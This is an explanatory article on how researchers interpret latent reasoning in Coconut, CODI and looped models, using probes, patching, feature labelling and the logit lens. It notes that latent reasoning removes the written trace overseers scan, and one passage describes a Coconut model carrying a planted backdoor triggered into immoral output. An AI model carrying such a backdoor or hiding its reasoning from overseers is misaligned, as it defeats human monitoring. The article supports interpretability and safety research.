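# Interpreting Latent Reasoning When Hidden States Have No Words Attached

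## What is latent reasoning, and which models do it?

Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that a language model carries from step to step in vectors of numbers and does not write out as text. Language models usually solve hard problems by writing out the intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving the answer. Models that reason latently leave out some or all of that text. One family of designs feeds an internal vector back into the model in place of the next word, and the other runs the same layers several times before producing a word. Developers want latent reasoning because it lets a small model use more computation on each word without training on long reasoning texts or holding them in memory, as Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. However, overseers lose the written trace. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues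 (2026) note in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* that this trace is an unreliable record of the computation, but that people can still scan it for harmful or misaligned behaviour.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with a vector, called the token's embedding. A stack of layers then transforms the vector at every position in the text, and each layer's output at a given position is called a hidden state. For example, Ouro-1.4B, a small open model, has 24 layers, hidden states of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, according to *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026).

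At the top of the stack, an output layer turns the last hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write this as

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the last hidden state at position $t$, $W$ is the output layer's matrix, and softmax rescales the scores so that they are positive and add up to one. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again.

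Positions exchange information through attention. At each layer, the network compares a vector from the current position (a query) with vectors from earlier positions (keys), then mixes in other vectors from those positions (values) according to how well the keys match the query. New text does not change the keys and values at earlier positions, so the model stores them for reuse in the attention cache, often called the key-value cache. Even when a model writes out its reasoning, later positions can therefore use what earlier positions computed as well as the words themselves.

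However, attention at a given layer can read only what earlier positions held at the same depth. What a position computes near the top of the stack can return to the bottom only through the token it produces, and one choice among 49,152 tokens carries less than 16 bits. The 2,048 numbers of the hidden state, at 16 bits each, take up 32,768 bits, although a network may not use all of them.

Although text is a narrow channel, a written chain of thought uses it to carry intermediate results forward. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the solution 10÷5=2, 2×2=4, 6×4=24 as a sample of its training data. This solution could answer the following word problem: a machine fills 10 bottles in 5 minutes, and a newer machine works twice as fast; how many bottles does the newer one fill in 6 minutes? Once the model writes "10÷5=2", the 2 becomes part of its input and goes through every layer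 while the model works out the 4. The 4 is then used in the same way to work out 24. A reader can see each machine's rate and the line in which a mistake first appears.

### Feeding the last state back: Coconut and CODI

Coconut, the design that Hao and colleagues introduced, takes the word out of this return path. A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. There the model picks no token. It takes its last hidden state and uses that vector as the next input, in the slot where an embedding would have gone. A second marker switches it back to producing text. Aswal and colleagues give a general form that covers both Coconut and its successor CODI, which in slightly simpler notation is

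$$h_t = F(x, z_1, \dots, z_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $F$ is the whole network read at its final position, and each $z$ is a latent thought, a hidden state that the model feeds back as the next input in place of a word. Indices start at zero, so $h_0$ comes from the question alone. In Coconut, $g$ leaves the vector unchanged, while in CODI it is a small two-layer network followed by a normalisation step.

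Given the bottle problem, a Coconut model for school arithmetic produces six latent thoughts and then the answer, 24. The thoughts are unlabeled vectors. Training did not require the second thought to contain the 2 or the fourth to contain the 4, even though it used two latent thoughts for every written step.

Hao and colleagues begin with ordinary training on written solutions. At stage $k$, they replace the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ latent thoughts. They use $c = 2$ for GSM8k, a standard collection of grade-school word problems. For the bottles problem, stage one has two latent thoughts followed by "2×2=4, 6×4=24" and the answer. Stage two has four latent thoughts, then "6×4=24" and the answer. Stage three has six latent thoughts and no written steps, and an extra stage after it handles problems whose solutions run longer than three steps. At every stage, the training loss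 counts only the text after the latent thoughts, so training changes the thoughts in whatever way makes that text easier to predict. Hao and colleagues stress that the objective does not train them to compress the steps they replaced.

Coconut needs the training stages to work well. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it solved 34.1% of the GSM8k problems. The same design trained directly in its final form solved 14.4%, no better than a model that had never seen any reasoning (16.5%). Written chain of thought did best, at 42.9%, but used 25 tokens per problem, compared with about eight for Coconut. Coconut did better on ProsQA, a set of invented logic puzzles in which the model has to find a path through a network of connected statements. It solved 97.0% of them, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. Hao and colleagues attribute this result to latent thoughts keeping several search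 paths open at once, while Aswal and colleagues explain it differently.

CODI gets rid of the stages. Shen and colleagues train one model in two roles at the same time. As teacher, the model receives the question with a written solution and learns to predict the solution and the answer. As student, it receives the question, generates six latent thoughts and learns to predict the answer. A third loss ties the two roles together at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer itself:

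$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{l=1}^{M} \left| h^{l}_{\mathrm{teacher}} - h^{l}_{\mathrm{student}} \right|$$

The sum runs over the $M$ layers, and only the student's side receives the correction. The idea is that a written solution shifts the hidden state at the colon, so a student that reproduces the shift has learned the effect of the reasoning without the text. Shen and colleagues derive this, but their derivation leaves out the softmax inside attention, so it is better taken as motivation than as proof. The experiments are more persuasive, with GPT-2 reaching 43.7% accuracy on GSM8k with the matching loss and 24.5% without it.

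The teacher's written solution leaves out the last step. For the bottles, it would contain 10÷5=2 and 2×2=4 but not 6×4=24. If the last step is included, the teacher can copy 24 straight from the text to the colon, and the student then learns to match a copied number instead of a calculated one. Including the last step lowered accuracy by twelve points, to 31.7%.

On GPT-2, CODI nearly matches written chain of thought (43.7% versus 44.1%) and runs about 2.7 times as fast. The gap is wider on a somewhat larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, where CODI reached 55.6% and written reasoning 61.6%. CODI's latent thoughts are difficult to interpret for the same reason as Coconut's. The training signal is applied at the colon and the answer, after all six vectors, so the vectors can take any form that produces the right result at those points.

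### Running the same layers again: looped models

A looped model adds no positions to the text. It adds depth, by sending the hidden states through the same block of layers repeatedly. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Looped Transformers*, draw the boundary at this point, so that a model like Coconut, which adds extra thought positions, does not count as looped. The idea itself goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Much of the interpretability work concerns Huginn-3.5B, which Geiping and colleagues built from three parts. Two layers, the prelude $P$, convert the input tokens $x$ into vectors $e$. Four layers form the recurrent block $R$. Two more, the coda $C$, convert the final state into token probabilities $p$:

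$$e = P(x), \qquad h_{t+1} = R(h_t, e), \qquad p = C(h_r)$$

In these equations $t$ counts loops, not positions in the text, and $r$ is the total number of loops. The starting state $h_0$ is random noise. With 32 loops, the eight physical layers unfold into 2 + 4×32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation.

The block receives the embedded input $e$ again at every loop. Geiping and colleagues explain this by comparison with gradient descent, which improves an estimate through small repeated corrections. Each correction has to use the data. If the data came in only at the start, the result would depend on where the process began. Re-injecting $e$, together with the random start, is meant to make the state settle in the same place wherever it starts.

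With the bottle problem, nothing appears between the question and the answer, not even an unlabelled slot. The state at the final position begins as noise and passes through the four layers 32 times, as do the states at all the question's positions. Then the coda produces 24. If the network ever represents the rates 2 and 4, nothing marks the loop or position where it does so. Looping makes written steps less necessary, but a looped model can still write a chain of thought, because it runs the loops again before writing each token.

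Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with a random number of loops, so that users could choose the number later. For each training step they drew

$$\tau \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\log \bar{r} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2,\ \sigma\right), \qquad r \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(e^{\tau}) + 1$$

with $\bar{r} = 32$ and $\sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Most draws fall below 32, and a long tail runs far above it. To keep memory use constant they sent the training signal back through the last eight loops only. The loss applies to the prediction after the final loop, which leaves the states before it, as Le and colleagues point out, without any target of their own. That is true of any single run. Over the whole of training, though, the coda has had to decode states after five loops, after twenty and after forty, so a state from the middle of a long run is probably less foreign to it than the bare design suggests. Random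 loop counts are still in use: *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) draws from the same kind of distribution, with mean depths of 4, 8 and 32, to turn an already trained model into a looped one.

Ouro differs from Huginn in several ways that matter for interpretation. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, describe two models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, which a team led from ByteDance trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. They loop the entire stack of layers, four times, and their update rule has no re-injected $e$: each loop receives only the output of the previous one. They also apply the output layer after every loop and train all four predictions. A small gate estimates after each loop the probability of stopping there, and the loss for a token is

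$$\sum_{t=1}^{4} p(t)\,\ell^{(t)} - \beta H(p)$$

where $\ell^{(t)}$ is the prediction error after loop $t$, $p(t)$ is the probability of stopping at that loop, and $H(p)$ measures how evenly those probabilities spread. Without the last term, training drives the gate towards always using all four loops. The upshot is that Ouro's state at the end of each loop has a trained translation into words, which Huginn's intermediate states lack within a run. What it translates into is a guess at the next token, and that need not have anything to do with an intermediate sum.

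Looping also produces more internal states to examine. Ouro-1.4B runs its 24 layers four times, which produces 96 layer outputs for each token. The attention cache grows in the same proportion because standard implementations store separate keys and values for every layer in every loop (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). The Nanbeige LLM Lab reports in *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) that sharing one cache between loops halved the memory but lost part of the improvement, so the lab kept the caches separate.

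Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its stack of layers twice and was trained that way from the start, on 28 trillion tokens. More than two passes brought little further gain and made training slower and less stable. Other looped models followed in November. SenseTime released the weights and code of SenseNova Loop-9B (TechNode, 2026, *SenseTime releases open-weight Loop-9B model that reuses layers for deeper computation*). *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) presented an open-weights model that runs its middle layers three times per token. Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, a flagship model with 750 billion parameters that runs one block of layers twice, according to *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly loops as well.

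Those of these developers who have given a number report two or three passes, compared with Huginn's 32. Some findings about Huginn concern how a state behaves over dozens of loops, and it is not obvious how much of this applies to a model that stops after two. Latent thoughts of the Coconut and CODI kind have a different limitation, scale. Hao and colleagues and Shen and colleagues used GPT-2 and a Llama model with one billion parameters in their experiments.

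### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers have two basic ways to study what an unlabelled hidden state does. They can try to read information from it, or they can change it and see what happens to the answer.

The standard tool for reading hidden states is a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts a property the researcher already knows. For the bottle problem, that property could be the new machine's rate. A researcher would collect the fourth latent thought from a few thousand similar problems, label each with the correct rate, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. If it predicts the rate well on the test problems, the hidden states contain information about the rate.

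A probe can score well even when the model's answer doesn't depend on the value the probe finds. Suppose a probe finds the value 2 in the second latent thought. The old machine fills 2 bottles a minute, but 2 is also the factor in "twice as fast", so the probe may have detected that part of the question instead of the rate. A sufficiently flexible probe could also do the division itself, from a state that holds only the 10 and the 5. Even if the state does hold the rate, later steps may not use it, because the model can read 10 and 5 from the attention cache and calculate the rate again.

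Changing a hidden state directly tests whether the model depends on it. The crudest change is ablation, which means deleting the state or overwriting it with something uninformative, such as zeros or an average. Aswal and colleagues delete all the latent thoughts, so the model goes straight from question to answer. A fall in accuracy suggests that the model needed something at those positions, although part of the fall may come from the input being unlike any in training. Unchanged accuracy is also hard to interpret, because networks often contain several circuits that produce the same behaviour. A model may rely on its latent thoughts when they are present and still perform as well without them.

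Activation patching is more delicate. It replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another. The clean run is the bottle problem as given, with the answer 24. The corrupted run has 15 bottles in place of 10, which makes the rates 3 and 6 and the answer 36. In the patched run the model works on the 15-bottle problem, but the researcher overwrites one latent thought, say the fourth, with the one saved from the clean run. If the answer moves from 36 towards 24, that latent thought carried something on which the answer depends. Aswal and colleagues measure the movement as

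$$\mathrm{IE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{clean} \,\|\, \text{patched})}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{clean} \,\|\, \text{corrupted})}$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, expresses how far one set of output probabilities lies from another. A score of 1 means that the patch restored the clean behaviour completely, 0 means that it did nothing, and a negative score means that it made matters worse.

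Patching a whole vector can show that the vector affects the answer, but not which part of it does. Even if a probe can read the new machine's rate from the fourth latent thought, and patching that thought changes the answer, the change may come from a different part of the vector than the one the probe reads. To test whether the part the probe reads affects the answer, the researcher has to alter only that part.

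Wang (2026) points out in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that extra steps can raise a model's accuracy just by giving it more computation, whatever the steps contain. Wang therefore gives most weight to interventions that hold the amount of computation fixed, and treats results from probes alone as suggestive. By that standard, ablation is weaker than patching, because deleting six latent thoughts also removes six passes through the network, while patching changes the contents of the thoughts and keeps the number of passes the same.

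## What is lost when a hidden state has no word attached?

A probe can find only the properties that a researcher has thought to label. To find others, researchers usually split a hidden state into parts and name each part by the words that go with it. Latent reasoning removes some of those words, though a looped model keeps more of them than a model that feeds back latent thoughts.

### How features get their names

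The usual tool for splitting a hidden state is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the state from a few entries in a long list. Researchers call these entries features. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give the equations, which in slightly different notation are

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

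Here $h$ is the hidden state, $a$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $a$ to zero. Each feature has a reading vector (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines when it is active, and a writing vector (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the reconstruction. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few features. Other lists of features are possible because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, no such training can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

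These equations don't involve words. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same method to images, turning the 768 numbers for each image patch into 8,192 features.

A feature has no words attached until someone describes what it stands for. One way to do this is to compare its writing vector with the output layer and list the tokens it makes more likely. For feature 0 at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, Liu and Deng's list includes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest", so "cold" would be a fair label. The more common way is to collect passages that activate the feature, highlight the tokens where it is active, and ask another language model for a description. *FADE* (2025) prompts that model to concentrate on the highlighted tokens, "ignoring broader sentence context unless absolutely necessary".

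Many features have no neat label even in ordinary models. Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if the tokens it promotes resemble each other in spelling and meaning and its effect falls on few of them. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma models passed, though this figure is rough because the cut-offs were set at the median of one layer. The labels do reflect what the features do. Switching off features that passed moved the score of the associated token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of matched size. A feature that fails the test may still have a function that no list of tokens would reveal, such as steering attention towards a position.

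### Three sources of token grounding

Token grounding means giving a feature a meaning through words, which can come from three places. Suppose a feature is active at "bottles" in "a machine fills 10 bottles in 5 minutes". It may respond to the word at that position, "bottles". It may help to predict the next word, "in". Or it may respond to the surrounding text, which is about a rate of work. In ordinary models, many features respond to the word at their position. In *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), 76% of features were activated by a single token.

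| Hidden state | Word at the position | Word predicted there | Surrounding text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | Yes | Yes, at the last layer | Yes |
| Latent thought (Coconut, CODI) | No | No training target | The question, identical for every thought |
| Ouro, end of a middle loop | Yes, through the first loop | Yes | Yes, identical for every loop |
| Huginn, middle loop | Yes, supplied again at every loop | Only through the coda | Yes, identical for every loop |

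A latent thought loses the first source completely, because the input at its position is a vector the model has just produced. It also loses the second, because Hao and colleagues leave latent thoughts out of Coconut's training loss. Even so, applying Coconut's output layer to a latent thought sometimes gives a sensible word.

The surrounding text is still available, but it is of limited use because the same question precedes all six latent thoughts. If a feature of the second thought is active whenever the question concerns speeds, the label "speeds" correctly describes when it is active. But the label doesn't show whether the second thought holds the old machine's rate, the new machine's rate or just a copy of the topic.

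In a looped model, every state still belongs to a position with a real token. Huginn re-injects that token's encoding at every loop. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) notes that Ouro uses the token embeddings only as its starting input. Information about the token therefore reaches Ouro's third loop only if the first two loops have preserved it or attention has brought it back.

The designs also differ in how directly a predicted word can be read from a hidden state. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) explains that an early Huginn state has to pass through the coda before the output layer can read it. Part of what a reader sees may therefore come from the coda. Ouro's states can go straight to the output layer, but even they translate best at the points where they were trained to be readable. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the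 Jacobian Lens*, tested the 2.6-billion-parameter version. At the ends of the first three loops, the favoured token matched the model's final choice up to 92% of the time. One layer before the end of the fourth loop, it matched only 71%, although that state is almost at the output.

The word at the position and the surrounding text stay the same from loop to loop. They can help explain what a feature responds to, but not what loop 20 adds to loop 19.

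*Beyond Dense States* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds sparse features into the step that produces each latent thought, alongside a plain linear path. Removing a few of the most active features lowered accuracy on school arithmetic, so the features matter to the answer. But the paper leaves systematic labelling of them to future work, even though its training ties each latent step to the words it replaces. Most of the computation also depends on the linear path, which is not split into features. Switching off all the sparse features lowered accuracy from 40.2% to 35.2%, while switching off the linear path lowered it to 0.3%.

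Instead of words, researchers can use task variables to interpret a hidden state. These are quantities known from the problem itself, such as the new machine's rate. Numbers in arithmetic problems are well suited to this, and *Scratchpad Thinking* combines an autoencoder with interventions on numerical features in CODI.

### Why the raw numbers have no meaning of their own

Two networks can behave identically yet have completely different numbers in the same positions of their hidden-state vectors. This makes it hard to interpret a hidden state without words by asking what, say, the seventeenth number in its vector stands for.

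Imagine a network whose hidden state has two numbers. For the bottle problem, the first holds the old machine's rate and the second holds the new machine's rate, so $h = (2, 4)$. The next layer multiplies the new rate by six minutes, using the reading weights $w = (0, 6)$, and gets $w \cdot h = 24$. Now rotate every state by about 37 degrees:

$$h' = Qh, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

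The state becomes $(-0.8,\ 4.4)$. The weights that write the state have to rotate too: the layer that used to write the new rate as $(0, 4)$ now writes $(-2.4,\ 3.2)$. The reading weights become $w' = Qw = (-3.6,\ 4.8)$. The answer is

$$w' \cdot h' = (-3.6)(-0.8) + (4.8)(4.4) = 2.88 + 21.12 = 24$$

The two networks also give the same answer to every other question. For example, if the newer machine works three times as fast, the original state is $(2, 6)$, the rotated state is $(-2, 6)$, and both networks answer 36. Raising the new rate from 4 to 6 changed only the second number in the original network, but it changed both numbers in the rotated one. Someone who had found "the new-rate number" in the original network would therefore find no such number in the rotated one.

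The relations between states stay the same. In both networks, the states for the two problems are 2 apart and the angle between them is about 8 degrees. Lengths, distances and angles are preserved for any pair of states because they all follow from dot products, and $Q^\top Q = I$ gives $(Qh_1)\cdot(Qh_2) = h_1 \cdot h_2$.

Fixed points also remain fixed points after the rotation. Suppose the network repeats the update $f(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}h + (1, 2)$, which settles at $(2, 4)$. The rotated update is $f'(h') = \tfrac{1}{2}h' + (-0.4,\ 2.2)$, which settles at $(-0.8,\ 4.4)$, which is $(2, 4)$ rotated.

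An intervention has the same causal effect in both networks if it is rotated along with the state. Adding $(0, 2)$ to the original state raises the answer by 12, and so does adding $(-1.2,\ 1.6)$ to the rotated state. Setting the second number to zero, however, is a different intervention in each network, and the original then outputs 0 while the rotated one outputs 2.88. Ablating single coordinates can therefore give different results for two networks that behave identically.

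### How free a real transformer is

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove the general version for transformers that use RMSNorm, a normalisation step that divides a vector by its size. Rotation doesn't change the size, so rotating a vector before or after normalisation gives the same result. The network still computes the same function after they rotate the embeddings, the weights that read from and write to the hidden state, and the output layer. The rotation applies to the state that passes between layers, but the units inside a layer stay distinct because the network applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately.

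Normalisation also limits this freedom. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of a vector's entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. Most normalisation layers also multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain. After a rotation, that scaling would have to act along axes that no longer line up with the coordinates, which one gain per coordinate can't express.

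Sweeney (2026) shows in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if the gains stay in place, one can in general only swap coordinates and flip their signs without changing the model's function. Coordinate 17 in one model can therefore be minus coordinate 203 in another that computes the same function. Moving the gains into the neighbouring weights makes any rotation possible again. In Coconut, the fed-back state has already passed through the final normalisation, so the feedback path would need the same adjustment.

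This freedom also holds in practice. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to a trained model with 200 million parameters, whose normalisation had no mean subtraction or separate gains, and the loss hardly changed. Even so, the coordinates of a trained model do not look random. In a comparable model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer took unusually large values. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the cause was Adam, a training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a small model trained without Adam had no preferred coordinates. An outlying coordinate may therefore reflect the training algorithm more than the problem the model is solving.

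The vocabulary imposes a stricter limit. A rotation must also apply to the embedding table and the output layer, so if the token vectors are held fixed and span the whole space, the space can't be rotated. These vectors serve as thousands of labelled reference points, and the angle between a state and the vector for "ice" stays the same however the whole space is rotated. A latent thought is in the same space, but training did not directly push it toward the right token vector.

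### The comparison with neuroscience

Neuroscientists have always had to work without such labels. They have to infer what a neuron represents from the stimulus or the animal's behaviour, which they can control or film. A researcher may call a neuron in a rat's brain a place cell, for example, after finding that it fires in one corner of the box. Electrodes record only a small share of the neurons involved, the activity is noisy, and no two trials are quite alike. Two animals also have no neurons in common, so researchers have to compare the relations between patterns of activity, much as with two networks whose hidden states differ by a rotation.

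Someone who studies a language model can record every number in every layer and loop, and can run the same problem again with a single change. For Huginn, exact repetition also requires keeping the random starting state the same. Derivatives are available too. Wang and Reid calculated how small changes to each layer's output, in every loop, affect later states:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{later}}}{\partial h_{\text{earlier}}}\right]$$

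with the average taken over 1,000 passages of text.

The model researcher may lack an equivalent of the rat's position in the box. For the bottle problem, the rates are plausible variables, but the model may not use them. For a question about law or ethics, it is much less clear what to look for. Exact derivatives don't solve this problem. Wang and Reid found that over many layers, the derivatives for different passages point in different directions and largely cancel when averaged. Only the few directions on which the passages agree still carry a recognisable concept.

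### Translating Neuralese

Another approach defines meaning without looking at the vector. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studies pairs of artificial agents that learn to cooperate by sending each other vectors. In one game, two cars have to cross an intersection without seeing each other. Nobody speaks both the agents' code and English, so there are no paired sentences to learn a translation from. The paper proposes that two messages mean the same thing if they produce the same belief in a listener.

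Let $x_a$ be what the speaker sees, $x_b$ what the listener sees, and $z$ the message. The listener's belief about the speaker's situation follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\, p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'} p(z \mid x_a')\, p(x_a', x_b)}$$

The mismatch between a vector $z$ and an English phrase $z'$ is the average divergence between the beliefs they produce, over the contexts in which both could occur:

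$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\beta(z, x_b)\,\|\,\beta(z', x_b)\big)\right]$$

The translation of $z$ is the phrase with the smallest $q$. Andreas and colleagues estimated the English side from people's written descriptions of colours and birds, and from about 400 driving games between human players.

"Translating Neuralese" considers and rejects a pragmatic criterion, under which messages mean the same if they make the listener act in the same way. Suppose one language has a name for every shape, another has only "few sides" and "many sides", and the listener must pull a lever according to the shape's size. Translating "hexagon" as "few sides" may get the listener to pull the right lever, although the description is false. Matching messages by the beliefs they produce in the listener gives "many sides". It also limits the loss in performance, since for a rational listener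 and rewards between 0 and 1, a mismatch in beliefs of at most $D$ lowers expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$.

Belief matching did best in both the colour and bird games, but driving was harder. A simulated human listener had to pick the speaker's true situation from two options, and it succeeded 57% of the time with messages translated by belief matching. It succeeded 50% of the time with random translations, 45% when the translation was the phrase people most often used in the same situations, and 77% with messages from real people.

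Andreas and colleagues suggest extending the idea to single models in which one part encodes an input and another decodes it. In a latent-reasoning model, an early step could be the speaker and a later step the listener, but the belief criterion does not carry over well, mainly because the speaker has no private information. Every later step of a Coconut model can read the question through attention. An ideal Bayesian listener who knows that the machine fills 10 bottles in 5 minutes already knows that the rate is 2, so no latent thought can change its beliefs, and every translation gets a perfect score. The latent thought saves the later steps some calculation, but Bayes' rule does not account for the work of calculating. A researcher could cut off the later steps' access to the question, but would then be studying the model under conditions it wasn't trained for.

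The method has two smaller obstacles. The first is that a network without randomness produces exactly one vector for each question, so an ideal listener could identify the question from the vector alone. Andreas and colleagues added noise to their messages, which removes this certainty, but for a private state the researcher would have to choose the amount of noise, and that choice would affect which states count as similar. The second is that the method needs human messages from the same game. Written solutions could supply phrases such as "10÷5=2", but the method always returns the closest phrase on the list, even if the model is doing something that no phrase describes.

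The pragmatic criterion transfers more easily because it depends only on what a state leads to. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, uses such a definition for a Coconut model with a planted backdoor. A sequence of latent thoughts counts as armed if adding a certain trigger to the prompt makes the model produce an immoral output. Applying this definition doesn't require decoding the vectors. But the problem with the shapes remains, since two states can lead to the same answer for different reasons. A latent thought that holds the new machine's rate and one that holds the final answer may both produce 24, and their effects differ only in another context. If the researcher patches each into a version of the problem that asks about seven minutes, a model that relies on the patched thought should answer 28 in the first case and 24 in the second.

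## How much can be read by translating latent states into words?

Training doesn't give a latent thought a word to predict, but a researcher can still apply the model's output layer to any hidden state of the right size. In school arithmetic, this recovers intermediate results from Coconut and CODI surprisingly often, but it works much less well on Huginn.

### The logit lens

The logit lens passes a hidden state $h$ through the model's final normalisation step and its output matrix $W$:

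$$p_{\text{lens}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)\big)$$

The logit lens gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers usually look at the top five or ten. In ordinary models they apply it to the middle layers to see how a prediction develops. Each layer adds its output to the state instead of overwriting it, so a word that ranks high at a middle layer has a fair chance of still ranking high at the last one. Using the lens this way in effect assumes that the remaining layers would not change the prediction much.

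A latent thought has already been through every layer, so applying the lens to it skips none. The reading instead depends on the assumption that the direction representing "4" when the model is about to output a word still represents "4" when the vector is about to be fed back in. One reason to expect this is that Coconut and CODI both start from ordinary language models, whose top-layer states all translate into words, and CODI continues to train the same weights on written solutions throughout. GPT-2 also uses a single matrix for its token embeddings and its output layer, so a Coconut thought that points towards "4" in the output layer resembles the embedding of "4", an input the model has already learned to use. But the training loss does not enforce any of this.

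The lens ranks tokens for any vector, including random noise, so a top token is weak evidence by itself. GPT-2's hidden state has 768 numbers and its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the full list of scores normally determines the normalised state exactly. Reading only the top ten tokens discards most of that information and misses any quantity that shifts thousands of scores slightly. Numbers that take several tokens to write, such as 0.5, also have no entry of their own in the list.

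### Intermediate results in CODI

Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the lens on a CODI model they had trained, with one billion parameters and six latent thoughts. They gave it 1,000 arithmetic problems, made by filling 20 templates with numbers from 1 to 10. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The solution is 3+5=8, 8×2=16, 8+16=24. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) later extended this work in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*

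The lens showed 8 at the third latent thought and 16 at the fifth, and the same two positions held the two intermediate values across the whole set. Most other tokens had low probability and made no clear sense. The final 24 did not appear at any thought, as expected, because the teacher's solutions in CODI's training leave out the last step. The intermediate values had high probability even on problems the model got wrong.

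To find out whether the model uses these values, Cywiński and colleagues overwrote one thought at a time with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy did not change when those problems had the same intermediate values, but when the values differed, it fell noticeably only at the third and fifth thoughts. The averaging also helps to show which part of the vector matters, because problems chosen only for their intermediate values have little else in common, so the average dilutes whatever else the vector contains.

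Another experiment tested whether patching a thought changes the answer as predicted. If the fifth thought in the team problem held 20 instead of 16, the answer should become 8+20=28. The predicted answers appeared far more often after this kind of patch than with no patch or a random vector, but they were still not very frequent. The question stayed in the model's input with its original numbers, and the model can partly work out the answer from those.

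Cywiński and colleagues therefore also blurred the numbers in the question by averaging the model's internal activity over 50 versions of it, after which the model was almost never right. Restoring the original latent thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% when the question was intact. Averaged latent thoughts from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, while averages from problems with different values did not help. So on these problems, the two intermediate values account for nearly everything the latent thoughts contribute, but the model gets more than half of its accuracy from also having the question.

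### Storing and computing in turn

*Scratchpad Thinking* reports that in a CODI model based on GPT-2, odd-numbered steps carry out operations and even-numbered steps store numbers for later use. When the researchers forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the odd-numbered steps. Interfering with features that represent numbers did the most damage at the even-numbered steps.

In *neverix's shortform*, the pseudonymous researcher neverix reproduced part of this by averaging attention over all layers and heads. Odd-numbered thoughts attended to the two numbers that an operation needs, and the lens showed the result. At even-numbered thoughts, the lens gave what looked like random characters. Each even-numbered thought attended most strongly to the thought just before it, and later operations attended to the even-numbered thought instead of the one where the result first appeared.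 This is consistent with the even-numbered thoughts holding copies of the results, although attention weights show only where a position reads from, not what information it takes.

The patching results from the Llama model do not fit this account neatly. In that model, the readable thoughts were the ones that mattered, and replacing the fourth thought with an average from problems with different values did no harm. The replacement should have done harm if the fourth thought held the working copy of 8. The two studies may disagree less than it seems, because they used different models and interventions, and which thoughts are "odd" or "even" depends on whether one counts from zero or one.

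The alternation also doesn't appear in all latent reasoning models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw something like it in CODI on GPT-2, only loosely in CODI on Llama, and not at all in Coconut.

### Are the latent thoughts needed at all?

Before trying to decode anything, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether the models depend on their latent thoughts. They used Coconut and CODI to train GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B on school arithmetic (GSM8k-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8k) and two sets of logic puzzles, ProsQA and PrOntoQA. They then stopped the reasoning after zero to five thoughts, forced the model to answer, and compared that answer with the one it gave after all six. The table gives the average share of the reasoning after which the answer no longer changed. For models that write out their reasoning, Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed whole written steps.

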